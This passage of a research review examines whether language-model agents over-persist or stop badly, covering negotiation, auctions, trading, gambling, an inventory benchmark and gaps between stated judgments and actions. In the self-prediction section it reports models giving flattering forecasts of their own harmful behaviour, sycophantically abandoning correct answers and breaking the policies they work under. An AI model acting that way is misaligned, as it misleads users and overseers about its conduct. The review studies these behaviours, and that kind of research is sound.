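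Some agents also keep haggling when they can gain nothing more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) capped negotiations at 30 rounds and included budgets below the seller's cost. After the seller had named its minimum, some buyers kept asking for a lower price until the rounds ran out. This was most common in weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which also went over budget in 11.8% of cases.

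These buyers persisted too long, but the study doesn't show that the rounds already spent were the reason. They might have done the same if the seller had named its minimum in the second round. Buyers with plenty of money had the opposite problem and tended to accept any price within their budget. Their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with tight budgets.

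### Auctions where the loser pays

The *dollar auction* is a classic example of escalation. Both bidders pay their final bids, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Suppose the prize is $20 and Alice has bid $19 against Bob's $20. If she stops, she loses $19. If she bids $21 and Bob stops, she loses only $1. Raising costs her another $2 for a chance at $20, so it is worthwhile if she thinks Bob is more than 10% likely to stop. The calculation is the same when the bids stand at $49 and $50.

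A bid far above the value of the prize can therefore follow the forward-looking rule. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) proves that in an auction with no upper limit, if one bidder always continues and the other always stops, neither can do better by changing strategy at any point. An experimenter would have to know what the bidder believed about its rival to find a sunk-cost error.

There is almost no evidence on how language models behave in auctions where every bidder pays. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games, and found no published comparison for this type of auction. The closest bidding example comes from *Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark based on a card game, in which DeepSeek V3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with no competing bids. The paper cautions against drawing strong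 conclusions from this, because the model may have valued the card highly or predicted that a rival would return. Simple programs also often raised their own bids, partly because an auction ended only when every bidder passed in the same round.

A *war of attrition* would be a cleaner test of escalation. Two players each pay a cost every round until one gives up and the other takes the prize. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) had language model agents play this game for a prize of 5 at a cost of 2 a round, but it examined which strategies the players settled on and how well they did together.

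The same game could test for a sunk-cost error if the rival had a fixed, stated chance of quitting each round. If that chance is 30%, another round costs 2 for an expected prize of 1.5, so the agent should quit whether it has already lost 2 or 40.

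## Trading, gambling and inventory over many rounds

In a game with stated odds, an agent can calculate when to quit. Traders, gamblers and inventory managers also decide each round whether to continue, but they usually have to infer the odds from their results, and they can see their past losses as they decide. Experiments in all three settings have found human-like errors. Trading agents are slightly more likely to sell when they hold a gain, even after controlling for the prices the agents expect. Gambling agents often play until they are broke, though it isn't clear that their earlier losses are the reason. In an inventory simulation, agents notice most problems quickly but still respond badly, sometimes doing too little and sometimes spending too much.

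### Selling winners and keeping losers

The *disposition effect* is the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. It resembles the sunk-cost error because it lets a past purchase price affect a present decision. If a share trades at $14, an investor who paid $10 for it and one who paid $18 own the same thing. Taxes aside, each should keep it only if it is likely to do better than whatever else $14 could buy.

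Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, describe the usual measure, which comes from a study of individual investors' trading records. To *realise* a gain or loss is to sell the holding. The measure compares two shares:

disposition effect = (gains realised ÷ all gains) − (losses realised ÷ all losses)

Suppose a trader had 60 chances to sell at a gain and took 15, and had 100 chances to sell at a loss and took 10. The proportions are 0.25 and 0.10, so the disposition effect is 0.15. Dividing by the number of chances matters because traders in a rising market sell more winners simply because they own more of them.

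A positive score isn't proof of an error. Investors have a good reason to sell winners if they expect high prices to fall back or don't want a single holding to dominate the portfolio.

Hashimoto and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two small open models for a single order, with a prompt that pushed them to buy or sell rather than wait. Each model held ten shares bought at $300. When the price was above $300, GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials if the price was at a record high, and in 85 if it had fallen from a higher peak. When the price was below $300, GPT-4o bought more shares in 90 trials at a record low and in 87 after a partial recovery. The other two models tended to do the same.

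This could be a very strong disposition effect, or the model could be buying after falls and selling after rises without considering what it had paid. Both would produce the same orders here, because the model had always bought at the starting price and so every gain was also a rise in the market.

### A market where every share is worth 14

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) also recorded what prices the agents expected. The simulated markets had either 20 copies of one model or 24 agents split between two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. Cash earned 5% interest a round. Each share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 a round, with equal probability, and the experimenters bought back all the shares for 14 each at the end. The average payment was 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 in every round,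 and the prompt stated this. In each round, the agents wrote down their plans, forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead and submitted orders.

There is only one kind of share, so an agent can't choose between a winner and a loser. Ouyang and Sui instead looked at whether an agent offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy. Agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to do this when the latest price was above the average price they had paid. When the regression also included the agents' own price forecasts, the difference was 3.3 points. (Both figures allow for differences between agents, rounds and runs. With an allowance for differences between agents only, they are 5.0 and 1.6.)

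Suppose an agent buys at 14, the price rises to 18, and the agent expects it to fall back. The agent should sell, but a researcher who doesn't know its forecast can't tell this sale from a disposition effect. To account for forecasts, the researcher must compare agents that expect the same prices but paid different amounts.

Even so, the control is incomplete. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the starting shares at 14, so if an agent never buys more, its shares show a gain exactly when they are overpriced. Such an agent should sell at 18 even if it expects the price to stay there, because 18 in cash earns 0.9 a round and the share pays only 0.7 on average. Some of the remaining 3.3 points may come from sales like these. A tighter test would compare agents in the same market and round, who face the same price but paid different amounts for their shares.

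Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists across all 14 models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others now well out of date. But their regression pools the models, and in markets with only DeepSeek V3 agents the price barely moved from 14, so there were almost no gains or losses to study.

The disposition effect may also do no harm in these markets. When Ouyang and Sui used prompts to strengthen it in every agent, the average price was 15.2, which is closer to the true value than the 17.0 in ordinary markets, although the difference could be due to chance. Prompts that encouraged agents to follow price trends raised the average to 22.3.

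### Loss aversion by instruction

*Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and it is a common explanation for holding on to losing investments. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, report that loss aversion keeps trading agents in a trading style that is losing money. They ran 32 agents on each of four older models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat. The agents traded five US stocks at real 2024 prices, relying either on price and volume data or on company accounts, and could switch between these styles every ten trading days.

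An agent scores higher the further its returns have fallen before it decides to keep its style. In a random pairing of a loss-averse agent with one that is not, the loss-averse agent has the higher score 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

However, the researchers had written the loss aversion into the prompts. Half of the agents had a persona with instructions to "hold or even add to losers" and to postpone major switches after a loss. The other half had instructions to treat sunk costs as irrelevant. The study therefore measures how closely the agents follow an assigned role, as does the experiment in which Barkett and colleagues had o4-mini play a vice-president.

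Li and colleagues also ran agents without personas, sorted them into two groups at random and found no difference between the groups' scores. This is a useful check on the scoring, but it can't show whether the models are loss-averse by default, because two random groups would match even if every agent were loss-averse. Some persona instructions also had less effect than others. The one that favoured following the crowd had a detectable effect in only one of the four models.

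### Playing on after a loss

*Loss chasing* means betting more, or playing longer, to win back money already lost. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, looked for it by giving six models $100 and a slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, and the best policy was not to play. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could choose any amount from $5 to $100, under 32 versions of the prompt.

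| Model | Went bankrupt, $10 bets | Went bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |

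The low figures for $10 bets mean little, because a player has to lose at least ten times to use up $100. When the models could choose how much to bet, they seem to have gone broke in different ways. Gemini placed a few very large bets, while Claude and Llama kept playing for nearly 30 rounds.

To measure loss chasing, Lee and colleagues take the bet as a share of the balance, *r*, and average how much it rises after each loss:

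loss-chasing index = average of max(0, (next *r* − current *r*) ÷ current *r*)

After a single loss, *r* rose by 58% on average with chosen bets and by 10% with fixed bets. But *r* is the share of the balance that is bet, so it can rise when the bet doesn't. For a player with $100, losing $10 and betting $10 again raises *r* from 10% to 11%, while losing $50 and betting $50 again raises it from 50% to 100%. The index is therefore higher for players who make larger bets, even if they never raise them, and the fixed $10 games don't correct for this. The index also counts decreases in *r* as zero, so a player who bet at random would still get a positive score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and treat the index as a measure of exposure after a loss. The dollar amounts bet after losses and after wins would be more informative.

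Their later experiments are better evidence. One gave three models the same maximum bet in both kinds of game. With fixed bets, the models had to stake the maximum every time, while with chosen bets they could stake less. They still went bankrupt more often when they chose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points. When allowed to bet up to $70, GPT-4o mini typically bet only $15 to $20 but played 17 to 20 rounds. A model can therefore persist too long in a losing game without raising its bets.

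In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it picked one bet at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could pick a new bet each round. The same change had a much smaller effect on Gemma, whose bankruptcies rose from 1% to 15%. Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing again after a loss enables loss chasing. But choosing again may instead just make it easier to keep playing, since a player who has lost $70 out of $100 can't cover another $70 bet but can afford a $5 one.

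None of these experiments varies the past loss alone. An experiment could do this by comparing a player who started with $100 and has $60 left with a player who started with $60, giving both the same machine and the same information about the odds. If the player who lost $40 bets more or plays longer, the loss is affecting its choices.

In a second task, the models chose among three losing gambles and a safe exit. Asking them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Some of the extra gambling follows from having a target, since a model aiming for $200 has to keep playing when it reaches $100. Raising the target is harder to justify, but models raised one they had stated outright in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt.

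### Rich and poor gamblers

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) describes a similar game played by GPT-4.1 with three personas. The rich one had $10,000 and played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one had $500 and played 7.8, and the poor one had $50 and played 37.4 out of a possible 50. Dubedy argues that the model reproduced prospect theory's predictions without instruction. But the prompts included instructions for the rich persona to avoid unnecessary risk and for the poor one to "take calculated risks", so the experiment again largely tests whether the model follows instructions.

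The bets show little sign of loss chasing. The poor persona's bets hardly changed after a streak of wins or losses, and the middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses.

Continuing to play wasn't always a mistake. All three machines paid double the bet on a win. On one, the player won half the time and so broke even on average. On another, the player won 35% of the time and lost an average of 30 cents per dollar bet. On the third, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five points with each loss, so a player could come out ahead by continuing after a losing streak.

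GPT-4.1 didn't know which machine it had and was bad at telling them apart, rating the even machine 60 out of 100 for fairness and the 35% machine 54. The poor persona's rating of the risk barely changed over 50 rounds. The model may have kept playing the 35% machine because it hadn't worked out that it was losing.

### Twenty-six weeks at an importer

*STOCKTAKE*, a benchmark by Deb and Krishnan (2026), is meant to distinguish agents that fail to notice a problem from agents that notice it but respond badly. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and must keep total costs low. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Sea freight costs $4 a unit at normal rates and takes about three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the next week and is limited to 20 units. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each sale missed for lack of stock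 costs $20.

Six hidden conditions affect these costs: demand, the main supplier's health, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only indirect signs, such as waiting times at the port, and some are misleading. The supplier's scorecard always shows a grade one step better than the true one, and a real canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm in its first week. The agent must write down its reasoning with every order.

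A random seed fixes all the shocks and readings in advance, and the agent's actions can't change them. Different agents can therefore face exactly the same 26 weeks. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds and compared each agent with two programs:

- **The simple rule** ignores every warning sign. Each week it tops up the stock on hand and on order to about 93 units.
- **The Bayesian policy** reads the same weekly report as the agent. It keeps a probability for each possible state of the six conditions and updates these by Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action with the lowest average cost from a short menu.

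The canal is an example of this updating. Once trouble is developing there, it has a 50% chance of becoming a real closure and a 20% chance of producing a false alarm. If traffic collapses, the probability of a real closure rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. The traffic figures a week later show whether the closure is real.

The example also shows that the comparison is slightly unfair to the agent. The Bayesian reference policy never sees the hidden conditions, but it has the 50% and 20% figures, while the agent has only the information that the two events look alike at first.

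### Noticing and responding

Deb and Krishnan use three measures. The *skill score* places the agent's cost between those of the two programs:

skill = (simple rule's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (simple rule's cost − Bayesian policy's cost)

On one seed, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Sonnet saved $562 and the Bayesian policy saved $2,169, so Sonnet's score is 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have saved money by ignoring the warning signs and following the simple rule.

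*Detection lag* is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it in its written reasoning. The *knowing-doing rate* is how often the agent still ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a current problem. Another model, GPT-5 mini, read the reasoning and recorded which problems the agent had named.

| Model | Problems detected | Average detection lag (weeks) | Knowing-doing rate | Skill score | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule |
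|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | 26% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly in acting on problems, not in noticing them. This is probably right for Sonnet, which overpaid to deal with real problems on the nine seeds where it did worse than the simple rule. On those seeds, it spent more on air freight alone than the whole difference in cost between it and the rule, and it placed about nine in ten of its air orders during a real disruption.

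The case is weaker for Grok and DeepSeek, because the detection figures don't account for false alarms. An agent that named all six problems every week would have a perfect detection rate and no lag, but could waste a lot of money on problems that weren't there. Deb and Krishnan didn't break down these two models' costs.

An agent can also name a problem without understanding it, since "the port is congested" counts as a detection whether the agent expects the congestion to last one week or eight. On the seed in the worked example, Sonnet spotted the congestion early and stopped ordering by sea, hoping it would ease. It later counted 104 units stuck in transit as ample cover and ended up with four weeks of empty shelves, each week costing $660 to $823. The Bayesian policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared. Sonnet may have failed to act on what it knew, but it may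 also have misjudged how long the congestion would last.

DeepSeek made the opposite mistake on another seed. It correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, bought air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way. It was still paying for these decisions after the canal reopened, and its skill score was −1.45.

GPT-5.4 used the protective measures less, which Deb and Krishnan count as a failure to act, but some of this inaction looks like good judgment. In 63% of the seeds with quality problems, the model never paid $40 to inspect a batch. At worst, 6% of units are defective, and each one costs $15 to rework and up to $20 in lost sales. An inspection catches about 70% of defects, so it saves at most 0.06 × 0.7 × $35, or about $1.47 a unit. It pays for itself only on batches of more than 27 units, and a normal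 week's demand is 20.

The knowing-doing rate is the least reliable measure. In problem weeks, every model ran out of stock more often when it had named the problem (24% to 34%) than when it hadn't (11% to 19%), presumably because severe problems are easier to notice. An order by sea also takes three weeks, so an agent can respond correctly to a problem and still run out. The rate was highest, at 34% to 43%, on the seeds with long port congestion. The Bayesian policy's rate in the same weeks would show how many of the stockouts were avoidable.

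### Longer simulations and failing suppliers

Deb and Krishnan also summarise several other business simulations. In Vending-Bench, agents that run a vending machine over 2,000 messages eventually stop behaving coherently, but not because they run out of space in the context window. RetailBench simulates a supermarket for 180 days, and only a few models last that long. AIM-Bench finds human-like biases in stock orders, including anchoring on earlier demand and orders that vary more than sales. None of the three scores agents' beliefs as well as their actions, so a poor result could come from misreading the business or mismanaging it.

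*STOCKTAKE* includes a supplier that can fail, which would be a natural place to look for escalation of commitment. The agent starts under contract to the cheapest supplier, whose deliveries can drop by half, stop for weeks or end for good. It can sign with a more reliable supplier at a higher price. Staying too long with the failing one would be over-persistence, but Deb and Krishnan don't report how quickly agents switched. Because the seeds are fixed, an experimenter could easily add a sunk-cost test by charging a non-refundable fee for the original contract in one run, waiving it in another with identical shocks, and checking whether agents that had paid the fee took longer to leave.

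## Whether a model's statements predict its actions

Agents in the *STOCKTAKE* inventory simulation usually named a problem in the week it began, but several still handled it badly. Statements and actions can also differ in other ways, and researchers often use the term *stated-revealed gap* for comparisons that have little in common. The table distinguishes four of these comparisons.

| Comparison | What the model says or does first | What researchers compare it with |
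|---|---|---|
| Principle and choice | Agrees that people should ignore money already spent | Its choice about one half-finished project |
| Forecast and action | Predicts that it would stop after three failed repairs | How many failed repairs it makes before stopping |
| Judgment and next action | Says that a search tool is returning nothing useful | Whether it searches again |
| Supplied and found evidence | Answers correctly with every document in the prompt | Its answer when it has to find the documents |

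General statements and forecasts are poor guides to what a particular model will do, and agents often fail to act on judgments they have just made. But part of the measured gap between statements and actions comes from how researchers ask the questions.

### General principles and concrete choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then put related choices to them in specific situations. They measured the difference as:

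deviation = | share of specific choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it |

A model that endorses a principle in all ten wordings but follows it in only six of ten situations has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of the paired answers behind those large averages don't contradict each other. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model is told that it is Peter and must choose between Veronica and Flora. A view about what most people do doesn't determine what Peter would choose. In another pair, the model is asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then has to pick "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral pronoun available.

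Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how much the lack of a neutral option matters. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and then choose actions in 3,000 written dilemmas where values conflict. The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

When models had to pick a side in both the value comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely across models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" in the value comparisons but not in the dilemmas, the correlation rose for most models and reached about 0.7 for Llama. When they could stay neutral in both, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

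Neutral answers don't count towards either ranking. Allowing them in the value comparisons removes answers that a model gives only because it has to choose, but allowing them in the dilemmas can leave very little to rank. If a model answers "depends" in 2,900 of the 3,000 dilemmas, and each of the other 100 sets one value against another, its ranking rests on about 12 comparisons per value. A correlation near zero may then reflect a shortage of data more than inconsistency between the two rankings. The 0.7 correlation suggests that a model's firm preferences predict its choices, but it leaves out the neutral answers, which every model gave to at least 48% of the value comparisons.

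Both studies call the choices in their scenarios "revealed", although those choices have no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to *Alignment Revisited* in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where they make 20 models do the tasks they choose. In one experiment, a model picks between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 80 or 160 items alphabetically, and then has to complete the version it picked. At the same output length, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

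That might help explain why GPT-5.4 so often stopped early when Cai and colleagues asked it to collect dozens of similar items, though nobody has tested the connection. Wang and colleagues' experiments show what models choose when they have to do the work. They don't show whether models would choose differently if they didn't have to do it, because the experiments didn't include that condition.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each model's preferences from its answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict its choices in the final round of several games. The model has no later round to plan for, so a wrong prediction can't come from misjudging how far ahead it was thinking. The most consistent mismatch between predicted and actual choices was in the money the model itself received.

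A model's answers can also be very consistent without having much influence on its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found no reliable effect when they tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work.

### Forecasts of a model's own behaviour

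In *Strangers to Themselves*, the most thorough test of self-prediction, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behave in nine evaluations, some of them agentic, and asked each model to predict its own results. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject after the user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% in every subject, so its forecast did not show where it was most likely to abandon a correct answer.

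The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour for several sources of prediction.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, with its measured results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
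| Other models, each about itself, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the model's forecasts of its behaviour, but the forecasts were just as good when the question was about AI agents in general as when it was about the model itself. Other models' forecasts about themselves predicted its behaviour slightly better than its own did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little knowledge of their own tendencies.

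Asking a model about itself changed its forecasts in one way, by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description forecast a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

The agentic results are the most relevant to coding or purchasing agents, but they are hard to interpret. In two evaluations of whether agents break the policies they work under, models differed greatly from one another, so self-knowledge could have improved their forecasts. Yet forecasts made from a description correlated with actual behavior at only 0.01 and 0.08. Even when models received the exact test material, they saw only the opening state of each task, and a long interaction is hard to forecast from its first message. Several of the strongest models also behaved almost identically in every agentic situation,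 which left little variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared small and frontier models only on single-turn evaluations, where the frontier models' forecasts were not detectably better.

None of the nine evaluations tests for sunk-cost errors. But if the same pattern holds for them, a model's statement that it would abandon a hopeless repair mostly describes what a good AI assistant would do.

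### Knowing and doing

A model might be poor at forecasting its behaviour in general but still act on a judgment it has just made. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024. The model had 50 turns to press buttons with different average rewards. Its instructions were to write out a standard algorithm, calculate a score for every button, and press the one with the highest score. The score was the button's average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, so a rarely pressed button could outrank one with a higher average.

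The model correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. Even when it did, it usually pressed the best button among those it had already tried (58% of the time by one figure in the paper and 64% by another), and it pressed the right one only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this a *knowing-doing gap*. The error resembles premature stopping, since the model settles on a familiar option when, by its own calculation, it should explore. The model performed almost as well as the algorithm when the software made it try every button at the start.

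Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, looked for a similar gap between confidence and action in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, the models estimated the chance of a future event and then bet on it at the odds from a prediction market. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 25%, the model should bet that the event will happen. Learning the market's odds might reasonably lower its estimate to 40%, but it should still bet the same way. No model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates more than half the time. The GPT models had no trouble choosing the right side of a bet on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

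In another experiment, closer to an agent's work, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool that, according to the prompt, would return reliably correct answers. They were instructed to use it only when unsure. Most models searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero.

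The size of this gap depends on how it is measured, as it did in *Mind the Gap*. On a scale where 1 means that actions follow confidence perfectly, Pal and colleagues found an average consistency of 0.47 when they estimated confidence from the probabilities of the model's output, 0.61 when they used its agreement with itself over repeated answers, and 0.36 when they used the percentage it stated. They accept that perhaps none of these estimates captures what the model relies on when it acts. They also elicited confidence in a separate conversation from the bet or the search, so the model's confidence may have differed between the two.

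A model's stated confidence can be useful to others even when the model does not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when wrong answers carried a high penalty. They lost far more than they would have by following a simple policy of declining based on their stated confidence.

### Searching on after judging the source useless

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, recorded the judgment and the action at the same point in the same run. Their agents used a search tool over ten paragraphs to answer questions that each depended on two facts. Each agent had eight actions, including the final answer. In some runs the tool broke and returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. It could fail throughout, recover after one, two or three failures, or start failing at the third result, so it was a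 mistake to abandon the tool at the first failure or to wait indefinitely for it to recover.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, and discarded the copy. The models called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time but rarely acted on this. After five "useless" judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered the question in at most 7% of cases, and most otherwise searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgments in a row on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, presumably from memory.

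The open models often called results useless in their own reasoning, and those remarks agreed with their separate answers to the researchers' question 87% to 96% of the time, so the question probably didn't create a judgment the models would never have formed. The agents also weren't simply acting on a belief that more searching would help. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

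### Permission, budgets and enforced rules

An agent that stops after six searches may be responding to six bad results, or it may always stop after six. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues compare histories of the same length:

contrast = P(answers, if it judged every result so far useless) − P(answers, if it judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful)

Suppose after four results an agent answers in 30% of the all-useless histories and 10% of the others. The contrast is +0.20, so the agent is more likely to stop and answer after a longer run of failures. An agent whose decision depends only on how many results it has seen scores zero. A negative score can be reasonable, because an agent that has already found something useful has more reason to answer.

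The table shows the contrast for two open models, along with their success rates averaged over the six ways the tool could behave.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B contrast | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3-32B contrast | Qwen3-32B success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.06 | 44.8% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
| Permission, plus a stated budget and counter | −0.20 | 46.4% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
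| Permission, plus a rule to answer after five useless results | −0.18 | 43.9% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
| Stated budget, plus a price for each call | −0.19 | 45.8% | +0.09 | 57.5% |
| Running count of useless results | −0.15 | 42.6% | not run | not run |
| Software enforces the five-result rule | +0.33 | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% |

Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B give up too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before receiving any real result on 55% of questions. The behavior of the two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, hardly changed.

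Stating the budget worked better, but the small models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget from eight actions to 16, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. With a broken tool, they made about twice as many calls and succeeded no more often.

Under the enforced rule, once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. The rule automatically produces the positive contrast, so the contrast isn't evidence that the agent learned anything. The rise in success of 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku 4.5 is more informative. Agents also answered at the same point when the budget doubled. A control that called results useless just as often, but at random, did worse. A crude program that counted shared words between the question and the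 result did about as well as the models' own judgments, so the benefit doesn't depend on special insight by the agent.

Not all the searching was an error. The basic prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or say that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so an agent had little reason to hurry. Even with a stated budget, an agent loses nothing by waiting until the deadline if calls carry no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B also succeeded more often with a stated budget (32.8%) than under the enforced rule (23.7%).

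The penalty for each call provides a fairer test. Each call carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer a reward of 1, so two more searches after five failures were worthwhile only if they raised the chance of success by at least ten percentage points. They couldn't, because a tool that had failed five times in a row never recovered in this environment. The small models still waited until the deadline to answer. But the agents had no information about how long a failure could last, whereas Zhang and colleagues had chosen the five-result threshold using questions from the same environment.

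These experiments can't isolate a sunk-cost error, because each useless result adds to both the effort spent and the evidence for stopping. In the small models, each further useless judgment lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points. The models may have been ignoring the evidence, or their past effort may have inclined them to continue despite it.

Larger models did better, but not consistently. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, and it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have taken effect. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool was broken, but it also answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions when the tool was about to recover. The agents in ImpasseBench also kept working after they had enough evidence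 to stop, but an explicit way to hand over the task helped them a great deal. Zhang and colleagues' agents could always end the run by answering, so the lack of a way to stop can't explain their behaviour.

### Evidence supplied and evidence found

Sometimes an agent acts on what it knows but has gathered too little information. Xiao and Yu, who used dead-end histories to test sunk cost, also ran an experiment on the order of search results. Each question had a right and a wrong candidate answer, with documents supporting both. The first page of results contained one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. Only the order of the two relevant documents changed. The agent could make three calls, each to run a search or open a document, before it had to answer.

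Putting the wrong candidate's document first made agents 7.6 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer. The effect was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was clear in nine of the ten models, but missing responses left even its direction uncertain for Fable 5. In a comparison condition without tools, the models received all the relevant documents in full, with either a right or a wrong one first. The researchers detected an order effect in only one of the ten models, Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points.

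The two conditions differ in too many ways to show that acting itself makes models more biased. The searching agent starts with snippets of about nine words and has to use a call to read a document, while the other model gets every text without making any calls. Xiao and Yu also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each order in the full-evidence condition. They therefore treat the result as a comparison of two overall settings, not as a test of any single difference.

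The balance of evidence also differs. In the printed example, three documents support the right candidate and two support the wrong one, so a model with all five can choose the candidate with more support. A searching agent that runs one search and opens both relevant documents finds one supporting each candidate, so it has no clear reason to prefer either. Letting the first result break a tie is a weakness, but it is less serious than ignoring better evidence. Many agents refused to choose, including GLM-5 in 89% of its searching runs.

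Records of which documents the agents opened suggest that the order effect has more than one cause. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't open the right candidate's document, and in none of the 58 runs where it did. Its errors came with incomplete reading, much like those of the shopping agents that bought an acceptable product from the first page. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right candidate's document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them, so more reading alone wouldn't have fixed its errors. The agents chose what to open, so these comparisons don't prove what caused the errors. Testing a model with a written question that supplies all the evidence might not reveal either pattern.

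### The missing sunk-cost comparison

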